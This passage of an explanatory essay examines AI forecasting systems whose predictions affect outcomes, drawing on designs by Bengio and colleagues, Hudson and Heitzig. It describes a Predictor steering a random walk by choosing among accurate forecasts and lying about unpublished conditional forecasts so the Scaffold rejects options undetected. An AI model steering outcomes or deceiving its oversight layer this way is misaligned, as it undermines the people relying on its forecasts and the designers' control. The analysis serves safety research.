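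If the designers count the startup's failure as harm, the Scaffold would publish the 90% forecast. A further check, the Guardrail, withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. The startup fails 60% of the time without an answer and 90% of the time after a forecast of 10%. The 10% forecast would therefore raise the log-odds of failure by about 1.8, and a Guardrail with a limit of 1 would block it. The 90% forecast would pass because it makes failure less likely.

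The Guardrail can also suppress accurate bad news. If the only accurate forecast were that a bank would probably face a run, and publishing it made a run much more likely, the Guardrail would withhold it. Depositors who knew the rule might then treat silence as a warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis.

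If no forecast would come true, the Scaffold can publish one that comes as close as possible. In Hudson's hospital, the closest forecast is 70%, which misses the resulting death rate by 20 points and leaves patients without extra care. Any higher forecast would save most of them but miss by more than 50 points. The Guardrail wouldn't rule out the 70% forecast if the hospital also gave no extra care when it had no prediction. The result can therefore depend on the order in which the designers apply their rules.

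### Can the Predictor still influence the choice?

A predictor that repeatedly chooses between accurate forecasts can gain a lot of control over the outcome. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the forecast whenever the forecast is from 25% to 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could keep the number close to 5 by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above 5.

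Bengio and colleagues' formal requirement for the Predictor rules out steering toward 5. If the available information makes two futures perfectly symmetrical, the Predictor must treat them alike. In this example, up and down are mirror images around zero, so a Predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at 3. Steering toward 5 would require 75% at both. But the requirement doesn't prevent steering toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a similar requirement for the training process is hard to test from a system's behavior.

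The Predictor could also influence the Scaffold by giving false answers about forecasts that the system doesn't publish. If it wrongly claimed that a 90% forecast would lead to only a 70% chance of success, the Scaffold would reject 90%, and nobody would find out. This is the problem of conditional questions again. Hudson uses competition to remove the reward for such lies, while Bengio and colleagues rely on training that never creates it.

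They prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does nothing to encourage. But neither number can be calculated directly in practice, and the argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

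An unintentional error could easily affect the choice between accurate forecasts, since the Predictor can learn little about the effect of announcing 90% from data on forecasts near 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of self-influencing predictions to the training data. These could teach the Predictor how such influence works in general, but not how a particular founder's investors would respond.

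The harm rule also needs a definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to human designers. If the designers were concerned about a competitor the startup might put out of business, the same rule could select 10%. Heitzig offers the smallest self-consistent set as an alternative rule for the Scaffold, which would then have to publish a set instead of a single forecast. That rule needs no definition of harm, but it would leave the founder with a 22% chance of success, compared with 90% under a rule that counted her failure as harm.
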